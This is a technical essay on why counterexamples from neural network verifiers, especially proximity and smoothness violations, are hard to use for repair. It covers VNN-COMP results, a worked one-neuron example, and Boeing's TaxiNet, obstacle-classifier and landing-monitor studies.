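# Why formal verification counterexamples for neural networks are hard to act on, and how proximity and smoothness violations can be used for repair

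## What a proximity or smoothness counterexample says and what it leaves out

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system obeys a stated rule in every case the rule covers, whereas testing can only sample those cases. Computer scientists have worked on proofs about ordinary programs for more than half a century. Since the late 2010s, a smaller field has tried to do the same for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set by training rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Much of the demand comes from safety-critical fields such as aviation, where a regulator has to approve a component before it flies.

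If the network breaks the rule being checked, the tool usually returns an input that shows the violation. Programmers can often trace such an input to a faulty line in ordinary code, but engineers usually cannot trace one to a specific fault in a neural network. This is hardest for two very common rules: that similar inputs should get similar outputs, and that outputs should not change abruptly.

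### How a verifier decides a property

Much of the work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a value z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network computes a single affine function, which is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. The part of the input space where this function applies is called a linear region. The network's output is continuous across the boundaries between regions, but its slope can change there.

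A property is a mathematical rule requiring the network's output to lie in a specified set for every input in another specified set. A very common property, local robustness, requires the predicted class to stay the same for every input within a perturbation radius ε of a given input x₀, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly. For images, distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel value, and a typical small radius is 1/255, one step on the 256-level brightness scale.

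A verifier is a program that either proves that a network has a property or returns a counterexample, unless it runs out of time. The counterexample is an input, or a pair of inputs, on which the network violates the property. A falsifier only searches for counterexamples and cannot prove that none exist.

Verifiers work mainly with bounds. For example, a verifier might need to prove that the tiny network h(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1.5 on inputs from −1 to 1. The crudest method computes the range of each neuron separately. Each neuron outputs between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which neither proves nor disproves the property. This method ignores that the two neurons are never both positive.

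One remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line in x instead of a constant. On this interval ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, so h is at most 1 and the property holds. Another remedy is to split into cases. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron is off and h = x. If x < 0, the first is off and h = −x. Either way h is at most 1. Case splitting always settles the property for a ReLU network eventually, because fixing every neuron as on or off leaves only a linear problem. However, n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases.

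*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two remedies. It propagates linear bounds through the network's layers on a GPU and optimizes them by gradient ascent. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases and adds a constraint for each case when recomputing the bounds.

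VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, has run since 2020 and gives a good public picture of what they can do. An instance is one network, one property and one time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2025, seven tools finished the competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and 3,373 instances in the regular track alone. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of those instances, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. A verifier that a Stony Brook University team produced in two months by directing an AI coding agent came second, with 3,108 solved. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, for synthetic logic problems that test the verifiers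 themselves, to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier.

Factors other than size can also make a network hard to verify. One 2026 problem set came from six image classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 local robustness properties of those networks. For one network, it timed out on about one property in seven.

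Finding counterexamples is easier than proving properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, follows the network's gradient to search for a violation, then tries to prove the property using bounds, without case splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's. An engineer can probably get plenty of counterexamples, but knowing what to do with them is harder.

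The 2026 organisers also tightened the test for a valid counterexample. Earlier rules allowed a small numerical tolerance on the constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it with an input just outside the permitted set, and both could count as right. Now the input has to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output with a fixed reference program. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. A counterexample that passes the strict check reliably shows that one network violates the property at one input.

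### Proximity and smoothness

Local robustness is a special case of a broader idea. Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum, define proximity using a test T that returns true when two things are close. For a trained program f and inputs a and b, proximity means

T(a, b) ⇒ T(f(a), f(b)).

If the inputs are close, so are the outputs. The definition leaves the meaning of "close" to whoever applies it.

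Van Wesel and Goodloe introduce proximity as an assumption that data samples with similar inputs have similar outputs, but the formula is about f, the program. If the correct output changes abruptly somewhere, a network that reproduces the change violates the formula even though it is correct. The memorandum lists proximity among the assumptions for its worked example, an automatic gearbox controller. Yet at some engine speed such a controller has to switch from holding its gear to shifting up, so two nearly identical states on either side of that speed get different actions.

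If the input space has no gaps, a classifier can satisfy proximity everywhere only by putting all inputs in a single class. Proximity here means that any two inputs within some fixed distance of each other must be in the same class. Any input can be reached from any other in steps shorter than that distance, and the class cannot change at any step. Researchers therefore check proximity only around chosen points, as in local robustness. Even then, some violations are unavoidable, because a classifier with a decision boundary fails for every x₀ closer than ε to it.

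Until recently there was also a practical reason to hold one of the two inputs fixed. The competition's old file format could not express a property over several runs of the same network. The 2026 format can, so a benchmark can now directly specify proximity between two free inputs.

Smoothness is the assumption that outputs change gradually from one value to the next. Van Wesel and Goodloe give the textbook definition, which requires derivatives of all orders everywhere in the domain, and note that the assumption is often but not always true. Taken literally, this definition excludes all but trivial ReLU networks, because ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and the network has no derivative wherever that jump reaches the output.

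In practice verifiers bound the slope instead. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in input:

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L · |a − b| for all a and b.

For a ReLU network, L is the steepest slope in any linear region. A smoothness property sets an upper bound on L, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than that bound allows for the distance between them. Bounding the slope also guarantees some proximity. If a classifier switches class when its score crosses zero, and its score at x₀ is m, then the class cannot change at any distance from x₀ below m/L.

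### Why a programmer gets more out of a counterexample

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys methods for producing evidence that a learned component is safe enough to use. Its discussion of formal verification contrasts learned components with ordinary software, where a counterexample guides the fix by "pointing to a particular block of code or execution sequence".

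Several experiments from 2026 support the software half of that contrast, though most of them concern a neighbouring task, the repair of proofs about programs. Verus is a verifier for programs written in Rust. Its users annotate their code with loop invariants, which are statements that must hold each time the program goes round a loop. An invariant can be wrong even when the code is right. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) gives the example of a binary search through a sorted list. The faulty invariant claims that every element from position `high` onwards is greater than the target. The counterexample is the list 1, 3, 5 with a target of 5 and `high` equal to 2. Counting from zero, the element at position 2 is 5, which is not greater than the target. Anyone who sees these values can also see that the claim should begin just after `high` instead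 of at it.

Sun and colleagues trained a language model to write out a failing state of this kind before attempting a repair. It solved 50.5% of 471 problems, against 39.3% for the same base model trained to reason in free form. They also gave three other models the final system's counterexamples for 118 hard failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 39.0% of these failures with the counterexamples and 31.4% with free-form diagnoses. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-Coder, which repaired 15.3% with the counterexamples and 13.6% with the diagnoses. The model makes up the counterexamples itself, so they may not be valid, and the results only show how useful concrete states are as hints.

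*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) isolates the effect better. A language model answered questions about what a machine must do under a set of requirements, a solver checked each answer, and the model had up to five attempts to repair a rejected answer. Feedback that named the violated requirement and gave a concrete state that violated it did 18.5 percentage points better than feedback that only named the requirement.

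The evidence is less direct for repairing program code. *PracRepair* (2026) describes a system that shows a language model the executed paths, branch outcomes and variable values of a failing run, then lets the model revise its patches using further feedback. On a standard collection of Java bugs, the system produced 89 correct patches without revision, 107 after one round and 119 after two. These failures came from tests, not a verifier.

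Even in software, a counterexample is much less useful when it isn't stated in the program's own terms. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Verus on a short function that finds the largest element of an array. Verus turned the annotated function into a query of 7,083 lines. The solver returned "unknown" and a log of 3,130 lines, in which one array element appears as `Poly!val!31` with a large arbitrary value. Yang and colleagues then had a language model write a small query using the program's own variables. This produced a counterexample that a person can check in their head: an array holding −1 and −1, with the loop at position 1 and the running maximum at 0.

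With counterexamples in this readable form, their system proved 71.9% of 146 tasks using DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 60.3% for repeated attempts with error messages alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 88.4% and 83.6%. A simpler version that only gave the model the counterexamples and asked for a fix did not reliably help. With Qwen3-Coder, it proved 65.8% of the tasks, below the 69.2% for error messages alone. The full system, which also diagnosed the type of error and checked which candidate repairs blocked the counterexamples, produced the consistent gains.

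A counterexample for a neural network is more like a solver log than a readable array. It is a list of pixel values or sensor readings, but the repair has to be made in the weights. Nothing between the input and the weights has a name and a purpose the way a variable or a loop in a program does.

Ashmore and colleagues list "Using proximity and smoothness violations to improve models" as open challenge MV07 (MV for model verification). They contrast these violations with semantic counterexamples, which describe failures by real-world factors and make the response fairly obvious. If an image classifier misses white cars on forest roads, its developers can collect more pictures of them. A pixel-level violation doesn't show developers what data to collect. The companion challenge, MV08, is broader and covers general methods for using any kind of performance failure to inform training. They noted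 that failures with a description could at least guide data collection, but nothing comparable existed for decisions about the model itself, such as its type or the settings of its training procedure.

### A network small enough to repair by hand

One neuron is enough to show the difficulty. Let

g(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5),

and let the class be positive when g(x) is above zero and negative when it is below. The output stays at 1 until x reaches 0.5, then falls with slope 4, and crosses zero at x = 0.75.

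Local robustness at x₀ = 0.4 with ε = 0.4 requires g to stay positive for every x from 0 to 0.8, since g(0.4) = 1. On that interval x − 0.5 is at most 0.3, so the minimum of g is 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, at x = 0.8. The verifier returns this point as the counterexample.

Repair means changing a trained network so that it satisfies a property it violated, while keeping its other behaviour. A modest change to any one of three obvious numbers in this network is enough to repair it.

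| Version | g(0.8) | g(0.84) | Class changes at x = | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.2 | −0.36 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Slope cut from 4 to 3 | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.833 | 3 |
| Threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 4 |
| Constant raised from 1 to 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.825 | 4 |

All three repairs make the property true on the whole interval, so a verifier would accept any of them. But at x = 0.84, the classifier with the moved threshold outputs the positive class, while the other two output the negative class. Neither the counterexample nor the property, which covers inputs only up to 0.8, gives a reason to prefer one repair over the others.

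It's also possible that none of these repairs is wanted. Suppose the real boundary between the two classes is at 0.75. Then the original network classifies every input correctly, and the only mistake is an ε large enough to reach across the boundary. Each repair would introduce errors in order to satisfy a bad rule. The verifier's output is the same as it would be if the network were wrong.

Suppose the engineer also wants the network to be smooth, with a slope of at most 2. The original network breaks this limit, for instance between inputs 0.6 and 0.8, where the output goes from 0.6 to −0.2. That is a change of 0.8 over a distance of 0.2, or a slope of 4. The three repaired networks have maximum slopes of 3, 4 and 4, so they also break the limit. Cutting the slope to 2 would satisfy both properties, but it would move the class boundary to x = 1.0. If the true boundary is at 0.75, the network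 would then misclassify every input between 0.75 and 1.0.

### Five questions the counterexample leaves open

To choose among these options, an engineer first has to know whether the offending input can occur at all. If x is a sensor reading that never exceeds 0.7 in service, then 0.8 is harmless. The problem is worse for realistic properties, because the sets they quantify over are usually boxes, which are convenient for computing bounds. The largest problem set in the 2026 competition, with 1,080 of the 3,373 regular instances, concerns sentence classifiers. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the proposers rewrote a sentence in many ways, converted each version into a point in a 30-dimensional space, and took the smallest box around all the points. Most of the box is empty space between rewrites, so a counterexample inside it need not correspond to any sentence. Another problem set defines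 its perturbations by tiny camera movements, but it records only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, so it also admits combinations of pixel values that no camera position would give. Ashmore and colleagues made the general point, under the label MV04, that a region around a point does little to indicate which real-world disturbances a system will meet or can tolerate.

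A proximity violation shows that two outputs differ when the rule requires them to agree, but not which of the two is wrong. Local robustness is defined by assuming that the label at x₀ is correct and holds over the whole neighbourhood, which is reasonable for a change of one brightness step but much less so for large changes. One of the competition's problem sets, from Collins Aerospace, uses networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor measurements, and its robustness properties perturb selected inputs by between 5% and 40%. A reading that is 40% higher could be noise, in which case a large change in the estimate is a fault, but it could also mean that the part is worn, which is what the network is meant to detect.

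The cause of the error is also hard to identify. In the toy network, changing the slope, the threshold or the constant alone could remove the violation, so we can't tell from the violation which of them caused it. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters to consider instead of three. The cause may also lie outside the weights. There may be too few training examples near 0.8, the training procedure may have rewarded steep changes, or the network may have too few neurons to fit the true boundary. These causes call for quite different responses, but a repair that edits weights treats them all the same way.

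A verifier could partly determine how far the error extends. In the example, every x above 0.75 and up to 0.8 breaks the robustness property, and the verifier returned one of them. Some tools, such as NNV from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexamples when the network is small enough for exact analysis. That set still includes only inputs the property covers, so it leaves out the network's behaviour at 0.84. The same affine function produces the output at 0.8 and at 0.84, so whatever is wrong at one is quite likely wrong at the other. The slope violation extends much further than the robustness violation, since it covers every pair of inputs above 0.5. Researchers who test repairs measure how far a fix extends as generalisation, meaning improvement on similar inputs that the repair was not given.

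The last unknown is what a repair would break. Raising the constant to 1.3 shifts the output for every input, including those far below 0.5 where nothing was wrong. In a classifier with many classes, a shift like that in one class's score could move inputs into that class from the others. Changing the slope or the threshold leaves everything below 0.5 untouched, but the threshold change also flips the class of all inputs between 0.75 and 0.85, a range twice as wide as the one that violated the property. Drawdown is the performance lost on inputs that the repair was not meant to change. Running the verifier again after each repair, as researchers have done in a loop with the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, catches new violations of the specified properties. It can't catch a loss of accuracy on inputs that no property covers, so an engineer also needs labelled data from the regions where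 the network worked before.

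## Boeing's taxiing system: counterexamples that named their causes

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Boeing built it for a research project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and how far its heading is from the runway's direction. A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

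*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at Boeing and the University of California found conditions in which TaxiNet failed, traced several failures to specific causes and retrained the network. They could do this because their counterexamples were semantic, meaning that each was a combination of conditions such as a time of day, a type of cloud and a starting position.

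### Setting up and scoring a run

The team searched for failures with VerifAI, a falsification toolkit from Berkeley. It samples a set of conditions and passes them to a flight simulator, X-Plane, which renders the camera images and models the aircraft's motion. VerifAI then scores the result.

Six values define a run: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its distance from the centreline, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The team specified the permitted values in Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes. The time ranged from 6 am to 6 pm. The aircraft started up to 2,000 m down the runway, up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 30° off the runway's direction. Two thirds of the runs had no rain and any of six cloud types. The rest had rain and only the cloud types that occur with it. TaxiNet then steered for 30 seconds.

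Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Many runs started further out, so the team gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within that distance and required it to stay there afterwards. Each run's score measures how far it passed or failed by. Under the standard definition for such rules, the score is 1.5 m minus the aircraft's largest distance from the centreline after the tenth second. A run whose largest distance is 0.9 m scores 0.6, and one whose largest distance is 31.5 m scores −30. VerifAI stored each run's conditions and score as a table row.

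### Diagnosing the failures

TaxiNet met the requirement in 55% of about 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. This gave the team around 1,800 counterexamples and about 2,200 successes to compare them with. Plotting the scores against one condition at a time was enough to reveal the main patterns.

TaxiNet passed almost every run in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which the team attributed to dim light. Starting distance made little difference except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the aircraft veered right off the runway. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the centreline and edge markings are obscured there.

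At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky. Too much light couldn't explain the afternoon result, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. Comparing images from different times, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Cloud makes the shadow much fainter, so they guessed that the shadow was causing the afternoon errors.

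They tested this directly in the X-Plane simulator by fixing the aircraft's starting position, removing the clouds and varying only the time of day, first with shadow rendering on and then with it off. The afternoon scores fluctuated strongly with shadows, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were turned off.

This can also be read as a proximity test. Two images from the same spot at the same time should count as close even if only one includes a shadow, yet TaxiNet's estimates for them differed enough to change the aircraft's path. The violation is easy to interpret because the images differ only in the shadow, which people can name.

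The fault could still have been in the controller. To check, the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading from the simulator and reran the counterexamples. Every run met the requirement, so the errors came from the network.

### Three retrained networks

The team then built new training sets of the same size as the original and kept the training settings unchanged. They sampled conditions from the Scenic program and captured one image for each, and the simulator supplied the correct answer. The generic version used random samples. The Halton version used a Halton sequence, which covers a space more evenly than random points do. For the specialised version, they changed the distribution of starting distances to favour the places where the network trained on the Halton version still performed poorly.

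| Version | Source of training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Whole scenario, random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Whole scenario, evenly spread | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | Extra images of the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The generic version performed consistently throughout the day under every type of cloud. Failures at the runway intersection were harder to fix, and the Halton version still performed badly there. The specialised version rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline, so it still broke the 1.5 m rule.

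The network retrained on the specialised set also did worse than the other two retrained versions over the rest of the runway. This isn't surprising, because the remaining 1,200 m supplied only 15% of the specialised set's images, down from 60%. The 400 m around the intersection supplied 50% and the first 400 m supplied 35%, each up from 20%. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger training set might be needed to improve further. They also say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy.

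### How much the counterexamples contributed

Most of the rise from 55% to 86% came from training sets that didn't depend on counterexamples. The generic and Halton sets, which account for the rise to 83%, covered the whole scenario, and the team had written that scenario before finding any failures. Anyone with the Scenic program and the simulator could have made both sets without running the falsifier. Targeting the failures added the last three points and reduced runway departures from 0.6% to 0.5%, a difference of about four runs in 4,000.

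The training images also came from the same scenario as the test runs, which probably helped. The counterexamples were still useful for showing that the original network was inadequate and in which conditions, but they weren't the main reason for the improvement.

A smaller experiment in the study's appendix tests this more directly. Starting from the generic version, the researchers enlarged its training set by 20% and trained for another 20 passes through the data. They tried three sources for the extra images:

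- With more images from the whole scenario, 85% of runs met the requirement.
- With images from a distribution that VerifAI had learned by repeatedly shifting its sampling towards failures, the figure was 82%, the same as before the extra training.
- With images of the runway intersection only, it fell to 73%.

The same number of extra images helped more when they were unrelated to the failures. The learned distribution was very narrow, with about 95% of its starting positions between 1,200 and 1,600 m.

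Too many intersection images can't be the full explanation for the drop to 73%. The stretch from 1,350 to 1,550 m makes up 10% of the generic set, and enlarging that set by 20% with images from the stretch raises its share to 25%. The stretch also makes up 25% of the specialised set, which has half its images in a 400 m band containing it, yet the specialised version reached 86%. The specialised version trained on a complete new set and kept the generic validation set, the images used to check progress during training. The 73% version continued from an already trained network and had intersection images added to its validation set. Either difference could matter, and nobody tested them separately. The results of adding counterexamples to a trained network and training a little longer, which is probably the most natural thing to try, are therefore likely to depend heavily on such details.

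### Error tables and the car detector

The idea of retraining on described failures came from an earlier project by some of the same Berkeley researchers. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues worked on squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in road images. Data augmentation enlarges a training set with artificial examples, usually altered copies of existing ones. The researchers proposed adding only new images that the network gets wrong.

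Their image generator pasted one to three cars onto a road background. It had fourteen settings, including the background, the car models and their positions, the brightness and the contrast. Because the generator had placed the cars, it could label every image automatically. The program sampled settings, rendered the image and ran the detector. An image counted as a counterexample if the detector's precision (the share of its detections that are real cars) or recall (the share of real cars that it detects) was below 0.75.

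Each counterexample went into the new training data and became a row in an error table, with columns for the generator's settings and descriptive features such as the colour of the car. In one table of 500 counterexamples, a forest road with one white car facing away and the other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. Dreossi and colleagues concluded that the model does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. Ashmore and colleagues took their example of an understandable failure from this work.

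The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because an error table holds only failures, so 13 appearances could mean that the detector is bad at this combination or that the generator produces it often. The TaxiNet table avoided this problem by recording every run. The analysis of numerical settings is also questionable. Dreossi and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the failures were most spread out. At one point they say that a setting with a large weight in this direction doesn't matter, because the detector fails whatever its value. Later they take large weights for car position, brightness and contrast as evidence that the detector is sensitive to those settings.

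Retraining did work, though. After training on 1,500 images, the detector initially had precision and recall of about 0.98 on ordinary test images. The researchers then tested it on a mixed set of counterexamples to the original detector, separate from those used for training. All figures are averages over five experiments.

| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.641 | 0.763 |
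| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 0.699 | 0.814 |
| 750 counterexamples, random search | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| 750 counterexamples, Halton search | 0.798 | 0.883 |
| 750 counterexamples, search moving towards failures | 0.784 | 0.787 |
| 250 counterexamples, search guided by the error table | 0.766 | 0.881 |

The error table's main benefit was efficiency. Searching only the settings it identified produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random search. For training, 250 images from the table-guided search were about as useful as 750 from random search. The search that moved towards known failures had the lowest recall of the counterexample methods, and Dreossi and colleagues credit the Halton sequence's good results to the variety of its images. This fits the poor results from narrow failure data in the TaxiNet appendix.

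Repeating the process didn't damage performance on ordinary images. For the best network, precision on the original test set rose from 0.985 to 0.997 after three rounds. New counterexamples also became harder to find. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers gave up on the fourth after more than 50. They treat this as informal evidence of growing reliability, which seems fair, though a long unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no counterexamples remain.

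There is no comparison with 750 fresh images from the generator, chosen regardless of whether the detector got them right. The cropped and blurred copies are a poor substitute because they contain no new scenes. In the TaxiNet appendix, fresh images were the comparison that outperformed the counterexamples.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Berkeley researchers built the method into the VerifAI toolkit, described in *VERIFAI* (2019). More recent versions usually replace the handmade image generator with a generative model or a reconstruction of real scenes.

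*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to ordinary image classifiers. In one task, a network decides whether the person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, suggests attributes such as hair colour, and a second model labels each photograph with them. An attribute value counts as a bug if it's rare and the classifier is unusually inaccurate on photographs that have it. An image generator then edits training photographs to have that value, a vision-language model removes bad edits, and the classifier trains again on the enlarged set. For one network, this reduced the number of bugs from 10 to 4 and raised overall accuracy from 90.7% to 91.7%.

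Xu and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis mattered. For a classifier based on the CLIP model, red hair and yellow hair were both rare, but accuracy was low only for yellow-haired people. Adding yellow-haired images raised accuracy on yellow-haired people by 5.1 points, while adding red-haired images lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.8 points. This supports diagnosing first, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because the red-haired group had less room to improve. Adding red-haired images also brought comparable gains on some other measures, including overall accuracy.

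*GH-ESD* (2025) describes a response that needs no new images. After finding that an object detector struggled with bicycles partially hidden by a person, the researchers located matching examples in the existing training data and gave them more weight. Bicycle detection improved significantly. Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, study a case closer to TaxiNet, a drone that uses its camera to land on a helipad. They use the success rate of simulated landings to choose how strongly to vary the scale and brightness of the training images. The failed landings don't become training examples, so this method makes less use of each failure.

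The best recent evidence on the value of targeting comes from *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies driving models that turn camera images into a planned path. The researchers inserted a parked vehicle, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it, into reconstructions of real streets. They used a failure map to record how often the model's plans led to a collision at each of four difficulty levels, then gave levels with more failures more of the next round's training scenes.

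For one model, ReCogDrive, the collision-free rate rose from 39.0% to 66.7% after a first round of training with equal numbers of scenes at each level. Further rounds guided by an updated failure map raised it to 75.1%, compared with 69.1% for the same amount of training with equal numbers of scenes throughout. Training on the scenario therefore added about 30 points, and targeting failures added another 6. The proportions are similar to TaxiNet's, although here targeting clearly beat the untargeted alternative.

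Luo and colleagues also paired every pedestrian scene with an identical one in which nobody steps out. When they left these matching scenes out of the training data, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, but only because the model had learned to brake indiscriminately. Its forward progress in the scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.67 to 0.22 on a normalised scale. A model trained only on failures can easily learn a crude rule like this, and it will appear to have improved if it is evaluated only on those failures.

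### What the simulator could not establish

All of TaxiNet's counterexamples came from simulation. To prove the 1.5 m requirement, a verifier would need a mathematical description of every image the camera could take in the permitted conditions and a model of how the aircraft moves. X-Plane can produce such images one at a time but doesn't supply a usable description of the whole set. *ScenicProver* (2025) partly addresses this by combining proofs about some parts of a system with simulated tests of others. On two example systems, this gave a stronger result for the same amount of testing, under assumptions that its developers consider reasonable.

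Later researchers found more failures in TaxiNet. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports unsafe behaviour near the edges of the runway and failures caused by the camera's position on one side of the aircraft. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal estimated the full set of starting states from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway. They showed that the size of the network's estimation errors can be a misleading guide to safety, because the aircraft recovered from some states with large errors but left the runway from others with small ones.

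They then added images from the unsafe set to the original training data and trained the network further. The unsafe set shrank by 20%, and the network's error fell by 10% on sample runs at an airport that had supplied none of the added images. But at that airport the retrained network was worse than the original in some states, and it still failed where another runway merged from the side, which the added images didn't cover. Chakraborty and colleagues also left the original network unchanged and trained a separate classifier to recognise dangerous images, so that the aircraft slowed whenever one appeared. This cut the unsafe set by 42%. They don't report the 20% and 42% reductions for identical conditions, but slowing down may well be the better first response when the cause of a failure is unclear.

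Simulated failures also have to carry over to real cameras and vehicles. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) addresses scenarios that look safe in simulation but may fail on the real system, using a limited number of real tests to correct the simulator's predictions. Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, uses a generative network to make simulated images look realistic. Retraining on these images improved accuracy more than retraining on images from any other method compared.

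Luo and colleagues tested three versions of their driving model in a real vehicle on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed the dummy safely in 1 of 5 trials, the version trained on fixed recordings of the scenes did so in 4 of 5, and a third version, which had also trained by driving in the simulator, did so in 2 of 5. In simulation, the third version had passed safely 86% of the time, compared with 43% for the version trained only on recordings. That advantage didn't appear on the track, though five trials are too few to rank the two versions.

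## Boeing's obstacle classifier and landing monitor: violations found by small input changes

The TaxiNet team could name causes because its counterexamples were conditions such as a time of day. Boeing built two other networks for DARPA, one that classifies obstacles in camera images and one that predicts collisions during a landing. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021), a group from Boeing and Imperial College London, checked the local robustness of both by making small changes to the raw numbers that enter each network.

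Their verifier, Venus, turns each check into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron gets a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If z is the neuron's weighted sum, y is its output and M is a number larger than z can ever be in size, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ.

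Setting δ to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. Further constraints keep the input within ε of the original and require a different class. Any solution to the whole system is a counterexample. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds.

### Twenty images at three radii

The obstacle classifier takes colour images of 255 × 255 pixels, or 195,075 input values, and has about 100,000 neurons. Boeing trained it only on ground vehicles and people. It should report anything else as an "open object", meaning a kind of obstacle it has never seen. Boeing tested this with pictures of aeroplanes. The network outputs confidences for "vehicle" and "person" that add up to one. If neither reaches its threshold, the classifier reports an "open object". Boeing chose the thresholds to balance a false alarm rate of 20% against an overall error rate of 30%.

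Kouvaros and colleagues picked 20 correctly classified images at random and gave Venus two hours for each check.

| Radius ε | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With so many timeouts, the results give only a range. Between 50% and 100% of the 20 images are not robust at ε = 0.01, and between 10% and 70% are not robust at ε = 0.001. Kouvaros and colleagues write that a longer time limit would allow Venus to certify the remaining images, but Venus could equally well find more counterexamples.

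The scale of the pixel values isn't stated. If the values run from 0 to 1, as is common, then ε = 0.01 allows a change of about two and a half brightness steps out of 255, and the two smaller radii allow less than one step. An ordinary 8-bit image file can't record a change smaller than one step, so unless later processing produces in-between values, each of the 20 proofs at the smallest radius covers only the original image.

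### The vehicle that became an "open object"

One of the counterexamples at ε = 0.01 was a slightly changed picture of a vehicle that the network classified as an open object. The person and vehicle confidences add up to one, so the network has a single score running from "person" to "vehicle", with "open object" in the middle of that range. The change therefore pushed the vehicle score below its threshold. The study doesn't give the scores, so we can't tell whether the original was just above the threshold or far above it.

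Only one of the five questions that a counterexample raises has a clear answer here. The output "open object" is wrong, because a change of two or three brightness steps doesn't turn a vehicle into anything else.

It is unknown whether the altered image could ever occur. The solver chose 195,075 changes together so that their combined effect would change the network's answer, and random camera noise would rarely combine in the same way. It is also unclear whether the violation comes from the training data, the weights, or a threshold that is too high. Lowering the threshold could remove the violation without changing any weights, but the network would then accept more unfamiliar objects as vehicles.

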